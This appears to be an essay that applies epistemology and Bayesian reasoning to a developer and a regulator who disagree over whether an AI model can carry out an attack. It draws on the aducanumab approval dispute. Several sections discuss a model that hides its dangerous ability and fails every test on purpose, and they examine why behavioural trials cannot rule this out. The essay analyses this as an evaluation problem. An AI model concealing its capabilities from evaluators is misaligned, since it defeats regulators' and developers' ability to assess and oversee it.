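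However, contextualists have a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the factivity problem. Suppose the regulator grants that the developer speaks truly, by its own lower standard, when it says, "We know that the model cannot carry out the attack." Even by a low standard, only something true can be known, so she has conceded that the model cannot carry out the attack, which she was declining to believe. Someone who already believes that the model is harmless can say that both parties are right, but the regulator can say only that the developer may be right if the model is in fact harmless.

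### Whether they are talking past each other

An obvious objection to contextualism is that John and Jeanine seem to disagree, but contextualism implies that they do not. If John means that he knows by an ordinary standard, and Jeanine means that he does not know by a stricter one, they do not contradict each other.

Chen replies that Jeanine is claiming both that John does not know by the stricter standard and that the stricter standard is the better one to use. John can dispute the second claim. Jeanine can argue for caution when lives are at stake, and John can answer that the reduction in risk sometimes does not justify what extra certainty requires. She might also claim that he does not know even by his own standard, which would be an ordinary disagreement.

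This reply shows that the developer and the regulator can disagree about something, but which standard to use is a practical question. Suppose the developer convinces the regulator that its standard is better because a stricter one would keep a useful tool from hospitals for years. If the model is harmless, the regulator can now truly say that the developer knows it is. But the model is just as likely to be holding back as before. She has gained a reason to talk as the developer does, and perhaps to grant the licence, but no reason to believe that the model is harmless.

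A regulator who rejects the developer's standard only because her role calls for a stricter one can keep her standard and still give the trials whatever weight they deserve. A justified belief can fall short of knowledge, so she can say that nobody knows the model is harmless, by the standard her job requires, and still think the trials make it very likely that it is. A regulator who considers the trials worthless may, for that reason, be unable to base a justified belief on them.

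### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on the cost of mistakes

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

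Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others, who may use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A doctor deciding whether to give a child polio vaccine from a certain batch and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different degrees of assurance that the batch is free of live virus, so a scientist can't serve both by simply accepting that it is. On this view, the developer should tell the regulator how likely the model is to be dangerous and let her decide what to do.

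Rudner had expected this reply and argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has a certain probability has accepted another hypothesis, about the probability, and must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right about a scientist's private opinions, but less so about a published figure, because the engineers who sign a report have to decide whether its numbers are good enough for others to rely on.

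Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make before they report a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on several occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Someone has to decide whether to count the borderline slides as tumours. Counting them makes a harmless chemical more likely to look dangerous, and leaving them out makes a dangerous one more likely to look harmless. Any probability the scientists later calculate depends on this choice.

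AI developers make similar choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left unclear whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it was more likely to overstate the model's abilities than to miss one. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI's report did not distinguish it from a purely technical choice.

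Such a choice could change the result of the 300 trials considerably. Suppose the model tried and failed 288 of them and refused the other 12. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%, as before, if the engineers count refusals as failures, but more than 6% if they count them as successes. A regulator who sees only the final figure adopts the engineers' view of which mistake would be worse.

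Jeffrey's supporters can reply that the engineers should publish the raw counts and let the regulator decide how to treat the refusals. This would work for choices that the engineers notice and can describe, but they also make many small choices in designing the tasks and test conditions, and nobody could list them all. The developer can therefore come close to Jeffrey's division of labour but not fully achieve it.

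Douglas thought that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but cannot take the place of evidence. A pathologist may ask for more proof before calling a chemical harmless because people could die if she is wrong, but she may not call it harmless because her employer sells it. So the developer's launch date is no reason to think that the model is harmless, and the regulator can't learn what the model can do from how terrible the attack would be.

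### The approval threshold

Once somebody has estimated a probability, a simple calculation shows how the cost of mistakes should affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, L the loss from approving an unsafe system, and B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that the only options are to approve or refuse. Then:

1. Approving goes wrong only if the system is unsafe, so its expected loss is pL.
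2. Refusing goes wrong only if the system is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B.
3. Approving is better when pL < (1 − p)B.
4. Rearranged, this is p(B + L) < B, or p < B/(B + L).

Only the ratio of L to B matters. The table shows the result for several ratios when p is 0.5%, with losses in multiples of B.

| L/B | Approve if p is below | Expected loss from approving | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
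|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.045 | 0.995 | Approve |
| 99 | 1% | 0.495 | 0.995 | Approve |
| 199 | 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.995 | Equal |
| 999 | 0.1% | 4.995 | 0.995 | Refuse |

If the developer's ratio is 9 and the regulator's is 999, the developer should approve and the regulator should refuse, even though they agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous. An observer who saw only their decisions might think they disagreed about the evidence.

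So both parties are being consistent, but either could have the wrong ratio. A developer collects the revenue from a successful product and may not have to pay for all the damage a dangerous one does. A regulator may lose her job over a disaster she licensed, while few people will hear of the useful products she kept off the market. Self-interest could therefore make the developer's ratio too low and the regulator's too high. If a licence is supposed to serve the public, the decision should use the public's ratio, and unless the case is very close, one of the two choices, approving or refusing, is a mistake. The regulator also has to be able to defend her figure for L. If she puts it at a billion times B, the chance of danger has to be below about one in a billion, and no developer could show that by testing.

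The parties can often do more research before they decide. Suppose a further test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but would delay its release. The developer, with a ratio of 9, faces an expected loss of 0.045B if it releases the model without the test, so the test is worth at most that much to it. The regulator would otherwise refuse, at an expected loss of 0.995B, so she should be willing to give up almost all of the model's benefit to get the test done. Both should therefore want the test if the delay would lose less than 0.045B, but they will disagree if it would lose between 0.045B and 0.995B.

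### Whether the stakes affect belief

At p = 0.5%, the regulator is 99.5% confident that the model is safe, but given her ratio, she is still right to refuse the licence. Acceptance and belief often differ in this way. If her standard of evidence is only a rule about when to approve, the developer's argument can justify her in being almost certain that the model is safe, even though she rejects the developer's standard.

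Some philosophers would deny that the regulator is justified in believing outright that the model is safe. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) that a person is justified in believing something only if it would be rational for her to act as though it were true. If the model is safe, licensing it is the best choice. The regulator cannot rationally license it, so on their view her belief is not justified. A developer with the same evidence but less to lose might be justified in believing that the model is safe.

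Awkwardly, this view seems to let a developer justify its belief more easily by caring less about the harm its model might do. But even if Fantl and McGrath are right, she can still be justified in being 99.5% confident. The dispute is about whether to call that confidence a justified belief when so much depends on it.

### When more trials can never be enough

The regulator's objection that behavioural tests alone cannot support such a serious claim may stem from the harm an error would cause, as well as from a disagreement about kinds of evidence.

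Suppose the regulator and the developer agree that there is a 0.4% chance that the model can carry out the attack and would hide this in every test. Such a model would fail every trial, so further failures don't make this possibility less likely, and the probability that the model can carry out the attack never falls below 0.4%. Enough trials can bring that probability below the developer's threshold of 10%, but no number of trials can bring it below the regulator's threshold of 0.1%. She needs evidence about hiding in particular, such as a demonstration that the developer can reliably detect it.

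A regulator who objects for this reason is not making a mistake about evidence. She agrees that failed trials support the claim, and she is as doubtful about hidden abilities as the developer is. The word "serious" is essential to her objection, because she would accept behavioural tests for a less dangerous ability. A regulator who holds that failed trials never support any claim of inability cannot use this defence, because the harm a mistake would cause cannot make evidence worthless.

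### Opposite decisions about aducanumab

In 2021 American and European regulators reached opposite conclusions about the drug aducanumab from largely the same trials. Biogen developed the drug, an antibody also known as Aduhelm, to treat Alzheimer's disease. It removes plaques of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Many researchers think these plaques help cause the disease, but removing them does not necessarily help patients.

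Biogen ran two large trials of identical design, Studies 301 and 302, and stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The fuller data that followed were more confusing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) includes minutes of the meetings where US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials discussed the results. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than patients on placebo, by 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. A small early trial, Study 103, also looked favourable, but in Study 301 patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

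In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021), a letter explaining the FDA's eventual decision to the committee's chairman. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. In December, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the European Commission on whether to authorise medicines, recommended refusal. Biogen asked it to reconsider but withdrew the application in April 2022, when the agency still recommended refusal, according to the EMA's *Aduhelm* page. Biogen also withdrew its applications in Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Australia that spring, according to the TGA's *Australian Public Assessment Report for Aduhelm* (2023).

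The law explains much of the difference. Standard approval in the United States requires two adequate and well-controlled trials, or one such trial with confirmatory evidence. Most members of the FDA's internal council thought Biogen had not met this requirement, as did Peter Stein, who directed the agency's office of new drugs. BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (2021) quotes his view that the data were "not sufficiently compelling or persuasive" for standard approval. The FDA's position on whether the trials had shown a benefit to patients was therefore close to the EMA's.

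But American law also allows accelerated approval for serious diseases. The company has to show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit, and that this effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA approved aducanumab this way, with the removal of plaques as the surrogate. European law has a conditional authorisation for drugs with incomplete clinical data, but PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* lists a positive balance of benefits and risks among its requirements. The EMA thought the benefits of aducanumab did not outweigh its risks, so this route would not have helped Biogen.

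The law cannot be the whole explanation, because the FDA also had to compare benefits and risks. Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's centre for evaluating drugs, reported in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the agency had concluded the benefits were greater. The two agencies also judged the dangers differently. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in 41% of patients on the high dose and 10% of those on placebo, though most of them had no symptoms. The FDA thought warnings and monitoring would be enough, but the European Medicines Agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021) says it was unclear whether doctors could properly monitor and manage these abnormalities in ordinary practice.

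The agencies also seem to have disagreed about kinds of evidence, but less than their public statements suggest. The EMA objected that nobody had established a link between removing plaques and clinical improvement. The FDA's *Aducanumab (marketed as Aduhelm) Information* likewise described the effect on plaques as "expected, but not established" to predict a benefit. The EMA was asking whether the link was established and the FDA whether it was reasonably likely, so both could have answered correctly.

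A clearer disagreement about evidence took place inside the FDA, where everyone had the same law and the same data. The agency's clinical pharmacologists compared groups of patients and found that the groups that lost more plaque tended to decline less. Its statisticians compared individual patients in Study 302 and found little or no correlation. Each side thought its own comparison was the informative one. After seeing the results, officials and Biogen also ran analyses to explain why Study 301 had failed. The clinical reviewers thought these analyses showed that Study 301 did not undermine Study 302, but the statisticians disagreed. The FDA overruled the statisticians, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The EMA had similar doubts. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*, it thought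 the later analyses were inconsistent and did not fit the original hypothesis.

The cost of error also influenced the FDA, as its officials acknowledged. The U.S. House of Representatives minutes record one council member's opinion that approving a useless drug would be worse than refusing a useful one, because millions of people might take the useless one and some would be harmed. A senior leader answered that patients had a progressive, irreversible disease and few treatments, and were willing to accept some uncertainty. In terms of the threshold, the council member was arguing for a large L and the senior leader for a large B. BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer's approval* (2021) reports that conversations with patients and their carers influenced the decision.

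Most of the council wanted a third trial before approval. Accelerated approval put the trial after approval instead. The promise of a later trial lowered L, since the FDA could take the drug off the market if the trial failed. But a mistake could have lasted a long time, because the FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete the trial, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the trial, so it never confirmed the benefit.

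It is much harder to tell how far the consequences of error explain the difference between the two agencies. Neither published a probability that the drug worked or an estimate of the harm from either kind of mistake, and the EMA's short public explanation does not discuss what patients would lose if the agency refused a drug that helped them. The consequences of error are also hard to separate from the law, because lawmakers who create a faster route for serious diseases have already decided that delay is especially harmful to those patients.

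The law probably mattered most to the American decision. The opinions of Stein and most of the council suggest that the FDA would have turned the drug down if standard approval had been the only route. Its officials still had to accept the evidence about plaques to use the faster route, which they considered partly because they were concerned for patients who could not wait. It is less certain whether the EMA would have approved the drug under American law. It might have agreed that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help, but it would still have doubted the drug's safety.

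## How far the same evidence should move each party

The regulator can count the 300 failed trials as evidence without treating them as proof. Evidence can raise the probability of a claim by a little or a lot, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount. Applying the rule to the developer and the regulator separates what each believed before the tests from how each interprets the results.

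### Bayes' rule and the 300 trials

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Call the model harmless if it cannot carry out the attack unaided and dangerous if it can, and say that it passes the tests if all 300 of its attempts fail. A 90% probability that the model is harmless is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a harmless model is certain to pass, the ratio is 1 divided by the probability that a dangerous model passes.

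The developer starts at 90% and thinks a dangerous model would pass 5% of the time:

1. The odds before the tests are 9 to 1.
2. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20.
3. The odds after the tests are 180 to 1, which is a probability of 99.4%.

The regulator starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and thinks a dangerous model would pass half the time. Her likelihood ratio is 2, so the tests raise her odds to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. The table shows the results if she and the developer swap starting points or likelihood ratios.

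| Probability before the tests | After, with a ratio of 20 | After, with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 66.7% |

Priors and likelihood ratios contribute about equally to the disagreement. The developer's final odds are 90 times the regulator's, because the developer's prior odds are 9 times hers and the developer's likelihood ratio is 10 times hers. If the regulator adopted either the developer's prior or the developer's likelihood ratio and kept her own value for the other, her final probability would be about 95%.

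By the regulator's own figures, the trials support the developer's conclusion but still leave a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous. That is too high for a licence, even at the developer's approval threshold of 10%.

A likelihood ratio can depend on prior opinions. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 5% chance of passing, as before, but the chance is about 0.2% for a model with a 2% success rate and about 74% for one with a 0.1% success rate. The probability that "a dangerous model" would pass is therefore an average over the ways a model could be dangerous, weighted by how likely each one is. So the two parties could have different ratios just because the regulator thinks hidden abilities are more common.

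### Why more tests stop helping

Suppose the regulator's 50% is the chance that a dangerous model would pass every test of this kind, however many the developer ran. It might be hiding its ability, or the practice tasks might leave out whatever makes the real attack possible. She thinks any other dangerous model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once by now. Let p be her probability before the tests that the model is harmless, and h the chance that a dangerous model would pass everything. No number of passes can take her above

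p / (p + (1 − p)h)

With p and h both at 50%, this is 0.5/0.75, or 66.7%. The 300 trials have already raised her confidence to that level, and 300,000 more would not change it.

Whether the developer's 5% imposes a similar limit depends on what it represents. If it is the chance that a model with a 1% success rate would get through by luck, another 300 passes would reduce it to 0.25% and raise the developer's probability to 99.97%. If it is the chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability, further passes cannot raise the developer's probability above 99.4%. The developer should therefore tell the regulator which it means.

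Reliability engineers have found the same ceiling in conventional software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who thinks a nuclear protection system may have no faults. The assessor also suspects that test results may be correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely whether or not the system is reliable. In the worst case that these beliefs allow, confidence levels off at a value given by almost the same formula as the one above, with the prior probability of correlated results in place of (1 − p)h.

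If the assessor is sure that the software has some faults, further successes can eventually reduce confidence. Even a very small failure rate should produce a failure sooner or later, so a long enough perfect record suggests that the test cases are too easy or that the equipment is missing failures. Salako and Zhao found that a few failures can then leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the results are not perfectly correlated.

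To get past her ceiling, the regulator needs evidence about the tests. Suppose engineers train twenty models to have a comparable ability and hide it, and the tests catch eighteen of them. If she began by treating every pass rate for dangerous models as equally likely, her estimate of that rate would fall from 50% to 3/22, or about 14%. Her likelihood ratio for the original 300 trials would rise to 7.3, and her probability that the model is harmless to 88%. To reach 99%, she would need the tests to catch 97 out of 97 such models. These figures assume that the tests catch models trained to hide an ability as often as models that learned to hide one by themselves.

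### What the agreement theorems assume

Several theorems seem to imply that rational people should agree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

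Two parties can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely possibilities, numbered here 1 to 4. The claim is that the truth is 1 or 4, and the truth is 1. Ann learns only that it is 1 or 2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Bob learns only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but Bob cannot rule out 3, and if it were 3, Ann would have learned only that it was 3 or 4 and would not know his figure. Suppose Bob announces his figure and Ann then repeats hers. If the truth were 3, his announcement would have ruled out 4 for her, and she would have dropped to zero. Bob can therefore rule out 3, so he moves to 1/2 and they agree.

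The developer and the regulator do not meet Aumann's first condition, a common prior. To share a prior, they must agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under each possibility, as well as how likely the possibilities are. They disagree about how often dangerous models pass, so the theorem would not apply even if both had started at 50%.

Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If Harsanyi is right, the developer's 90% and the regulator's 50% must come from different information or from a mistake, and each should ask how the other arrived at their figure. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. But he did not consider this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each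 other of systematic biases.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 allows different priors but requires the same data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain, in the sense of probability 1, that their forecasts of all future data will come together as the data accumulate. It illustrates this kind of merging with two people who start out expecting a coin to land heads 11% and 89% of the time. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, both expect heads about 64% of the time. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias.)

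But the developer and the regulator could agree about future data and still disagree about what explains it. After thousands of passes, both would expect the model to show no dangerous ability in the next trial. The regulator would expect this whether the model was harmless or hiding its ability, so their forecasts could come to match while she stayed at 66.7%.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a very small doubt about how to read evidence can prevent agreement. In a simplified version of their example, two people watch an endless series of signals about which of two states the world is in. One expects informative signals to be right almost exactly 80% of the time, and the other expects almost exactly 81%. Both allow a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing. If the share of signals favoring one state settles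 at 80%, the first person becomes almost certain of that state. The second expected a different share from informative signals, so he concludes that these mean nothing and returns to his prior. If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, they end up at least 1/3 apart. Before seeing any signals, each is almost certain that he will learn the true state and that the other will not.

The example depends on each person having a very narrow expectation, and not every small doubt has this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in a standard version of their model, agreement survives if people consider large departures from what they expect extremely unlikely, as with a normal distribution. It fails under distributions that make large departures more likely. Even then, the two people's beliefs can be close for a long time before agreement fails. The result therefore undermines the assumption that enough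 shared data will always bring a developer and a regulator to agree, but it does not show that they are bound to disagree.

Shared evidence can even drive people apart. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that the person who starts out more confident of a claim will become more confident, and the other less confident, exactly when the first person's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the second's is below 1. This could happen with the 300 trials if some of the practice tasks are fairly easy. Suppose the regulator thinks a harmless model would have a 30% chance of failing every attempt, while a dangerous one would have a 60% chance because it might be hiding its ability. Her ratio is then 1/2, and seeing the model fail every attempt lowers her probability that it is harmless from 50% to 33%.

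Starting from the same probability would not prevent this. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people agree that a coin is fair but disagree about the answer to a yes-or-no question, with one giving "yes" a probability of 10% and the other 90%. Both give a probability of 50% to the claim that the coin will match the answer, with heads for yes and tails for no. When the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if the answer is yes, so one person now gives it 10% and the other 90%. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that persistent disagreement is not by itself a sign that anyone is irrational. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes that two people agree about what has zero probability, but Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires this.

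### Conclusions that hold for many priors

If the two sides cannot agree on a prior, they may still agree on some conditions that any reasonable prior should meet, and ask what follows from all the priors that meet them. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, takes this approach. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a certain figure, and then calculates the worst result that any prior fitting those beliefs could give.

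Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much difference this can make. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a new system's chance of causing an accident each time it operates is at most one in a billion, and they are sure that it is no worse than one in a thousand. The worst-case probability of an accident the next time it operates is:

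0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is about ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Reducing the chance of an error in the safety argument would therefore help far more than claiming one in a trillion instead, which would make almost no difference. That chance may not be small, since Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind such claims are often wrong.

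In the running example, suppose the two sides agree only that the model was at least 50% likely to be harmless before the tests, and that a dangerous model would pass at most half the time. Every prior and likelihood ratio that meets these conditions gives a probability of at least 66.7% that the model is harmless, given that it passed. Both sides can accept this conclusion, although it is much weaker than the one the developer wanted. If they agreed that a dangerous model would pass at most 10% of the time, the minimum would rise to 90.9%.

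The method can require a great deal of testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many consecutive successes would justify 99% confidence that a system would handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602, while one who keeps only the probabilities this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861. If the agreed conditions are too weak, the method may give no assurance, however many successes the assessor observes.

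Taking the worst case over priors also does not protect against an error in the statistical model. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, an assessor sees 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, he can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.005%. If he allows a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the bound rises to 10%. The two sides therefore have to agree about both the priors and how the tests work, and this regulator and developer disagree about how the tests work.

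### Discounting the other side's evidence

So far the regulator has accepted that the developer reports its results accurately. If she trusts the developer less because it disagrees with her, the disagreement can sustain itself. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists choosing between two options, such as an old and a new treatment. The scientists all know that the old treatment works half the time, but not that the new one is slightly better. They start with random opinions. Those who think the new treatment is better test it, and everyone sees all the results.

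In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, when scientists took one another's results at face value, every community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. In a second version, the scientists trusted a colleague's results less the further the colleague's opinion was from their own, and ignored those results if the gap was large enough. Across all settings, 50% of these simulations ended in lasting polarisation, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages, which depend on the settings, too seriously, but stronger distrust consistently produced more polarisation and more false beliefs.

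In one of their examples, two scientists are 60% and 30% confident in the new treatment. The first tests it ten times, sees seven successes and becomes 88% confident. The second sees the same results but discounts them, and becomes only 45% confident. Both have moved in the right direction, but they are now 43 points apart instead of 30, so the second will discount the next results even more heavily.

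The same rule would make a large difference to the regulator. Suppose she accepts the developer's likelihood ratio of 20. If she were certain of the results, she would reach 95.2%. But the two start 40 points apart, and in a version of the model where people ignore results from anyone more than 50 points away, she would rise only to about 59%. Her distrust would hold her belief down more than the dispute over how often dangerous models pass, which left her at 66.7%.

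The agents in these simulations polarise even though none of them lies or has an interest in the outcome. This limits what the simulations imply for a regulator, who has good reason to be careful with evidence chosen by an interested party. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that ignoring biased sources can help a community. The agents in their model go wrong by treating disagreement as a sign of unreliability. If the regulator doubts the developer's results, she should look for signs of misreporting or have someone else repeat some of the trials. O'Connor and Weatherall similarly suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since each side may trust that group more than it trusts the other side.

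### Whether a rejected standard is a likelihood ratio

Many of the regulator's objections fit into Bayes' rule. If she thinks models often hide their abilities, she should use a ratio closer to 1. If she distrusts the developer's report, she can ask how likely the developer would be to report 300 failures if they had happened and if they had not. In the example above, her distrust reduces the ratio from 20 to about 1.4. O'Connor and Weatherall note that one can rewrite the distrust in their model as probabilities of this kind.

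Stating an objection as a ratio can also show that it is mistaken. A regulator who holds that failed trials never support a claim of inability must use a ratio of exactly 1. If a harmless model would be certain to fail every trial, a ratio of 1 means that every dangerous model would be certain to fail them all too. She probably does not believe that. If she admits that even one dangerous model in ten would have succeeded at least once, her ratio is about 1.1, and the trials slightly support the claim.

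Some standards cannot be expressed as likelihood ratios, because they are not about how strongly the evidence supports the claim. They may set the confidence needed for a licence, for example, or define what counts as harm. A regulator might also refuse to consider any test that outsiders cannot repeat, much as a court may exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, however convincing it is. Giving such a test a ratio of 1 would lead to the same decision but misrepresent her beliefs, since she may think the excluded results are very strong evidence and still have good reason not to accept a claim on that basis.

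She may also have no definite view about how often dangerous models would pass. Nielsen and Stewart discuss representing such uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the model is harmless and can say only that between 5% and 100% of dangerous models would pass. After the trials, her probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95.2%. The bottom of that range is still where she started, and the developer can raise it only by showing her that the tests would catch at least some dangerous models.

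## What the regulator can learn from the developer's confidence and disclosures

Besides the test results, the regulator knows that the developer, which has worked with the model for months, is 99.4% confident that it is harmless. People often believe something because a better-informed person does, even when they can't check that person's reasoning. A regulator who gives little weight to the 300 trials could likewise treat the developer's confidence as evidence. However, the developer wants a licence, and it chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

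### When to take the developer's word

Philosophers call anything one person tells another testimony. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is likely to be right. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it. The regulator has a reason for doubt because the developer profits if she believes what it says. So on both views she needs some evidence that the developer is sincere and competent.

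A statement supports a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. If a developer would call its model harmless in every licence application, whatever its engineers thought, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the regulator no evidence that the model is harmless. The engineers' real opinion may be better evidence, but the regulator has to infer it from something harder to fake than a sentence in an application.

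Admissions against the developer's interest are one sign of candour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. But a general caveat like this does the developer little harm, so a specific unfavourable result would be better evidence of candour.

Costly actions can also be evidence that a developer is sincere, though a sincere developer can still be wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited such actions in a reply to a critic, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Such an action is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a less sincere company would have been less likely to take it. thezvi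 accepts that the actions Amodei listed were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

Suppose the regulator believes the engineers are sincere. If their confidence comes entirely from the 300 trials, which she has already taken into account, treating it as further evidence would count the trials twice. Their confidence adds something only if they know things that are not in the file, such as how the model behaved in months of ordinary use, or if they are better than she is at judging this kind of evidence. She will doubt that they are better, because she rejects their way of judging it. But if she learned that people who use the developer's standard usually turn out to be right, she would have reason both to believe the engineers' conclusion and to reconsider her objection to the standard.

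### Goldman on choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their past records, how many other experts agree with each, and what third parties think of each one's expertise.

A novice who cannot follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. The number of experts on each side matters less than it seems. Goldman pointed out that a guru's disciples add no support to his opinion if they would have agreed with whatever he said. So a hundred of the developer's employees who all read the same internal report give the regulator little more evidence than one would, unless some of them would have spoken up if the report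 were wrong.

The regulator fully understands the argument, but she has some of a novice's difficulties because she cannot judge the developer's way of reading tests by any standard that both accept. The developer's skill in argument will not help her if every argument presupposes the disputed standard. Credentials have a similar weakness, because the people who award them may have learned that standard at the same universities as the developer. Evidence about the developer's interests gives her a reason for caution, but it does not show whether the model is dangerous. Past records avoid these problems better than the other kinds of evidence, and Goldman thought they might be the novice's best source.

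### Equally informed people who disagree

If the regulator came to think the developer was as well informed as she is and as good at weighing evidence, she would consider the developer what philosophers call an epistemic peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defended the equal weight view, the view that one should give a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Matheson also recommends this.

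Elga's argument for giving a peer's judgement the same weight as one's own resembles Horowitz's objection to trusting tests one thinks worthless. If two friends with equally good eyesight kept disagreeing about close horse races, and each could reasonably favour her own judgement every time, each could conclude that she was the better judge without ever finding out which horses had won.

Giving both sides equal weight does not settle what they should believe, because the result depends on how their probabilities are combined. The developer puts the probability of safety at 99.4%, and the regulator, on her first set of figures, puts it at 66.7%. The average of these probabilities is 83%, but the geometric mean of the corresponding odds, 180 to 1 and 2 to 1, is about 19 to 1, or 95%. The developer's approval threshold allows a 10% chance of danger, so the first method leads to a refusal and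 the second to a licence.

Thomas Kelly rejected the equal weight view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) and again in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). He objected that it lets opinions about the evidence outweigh the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. The equal weight view seems to make it reasonable for them to settle on 80%. Kelly held that what a person should believe depends on all her evidence, which includes the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who read the original evidence correctly may therefore have to adjust her confidence less than someone who misread it.

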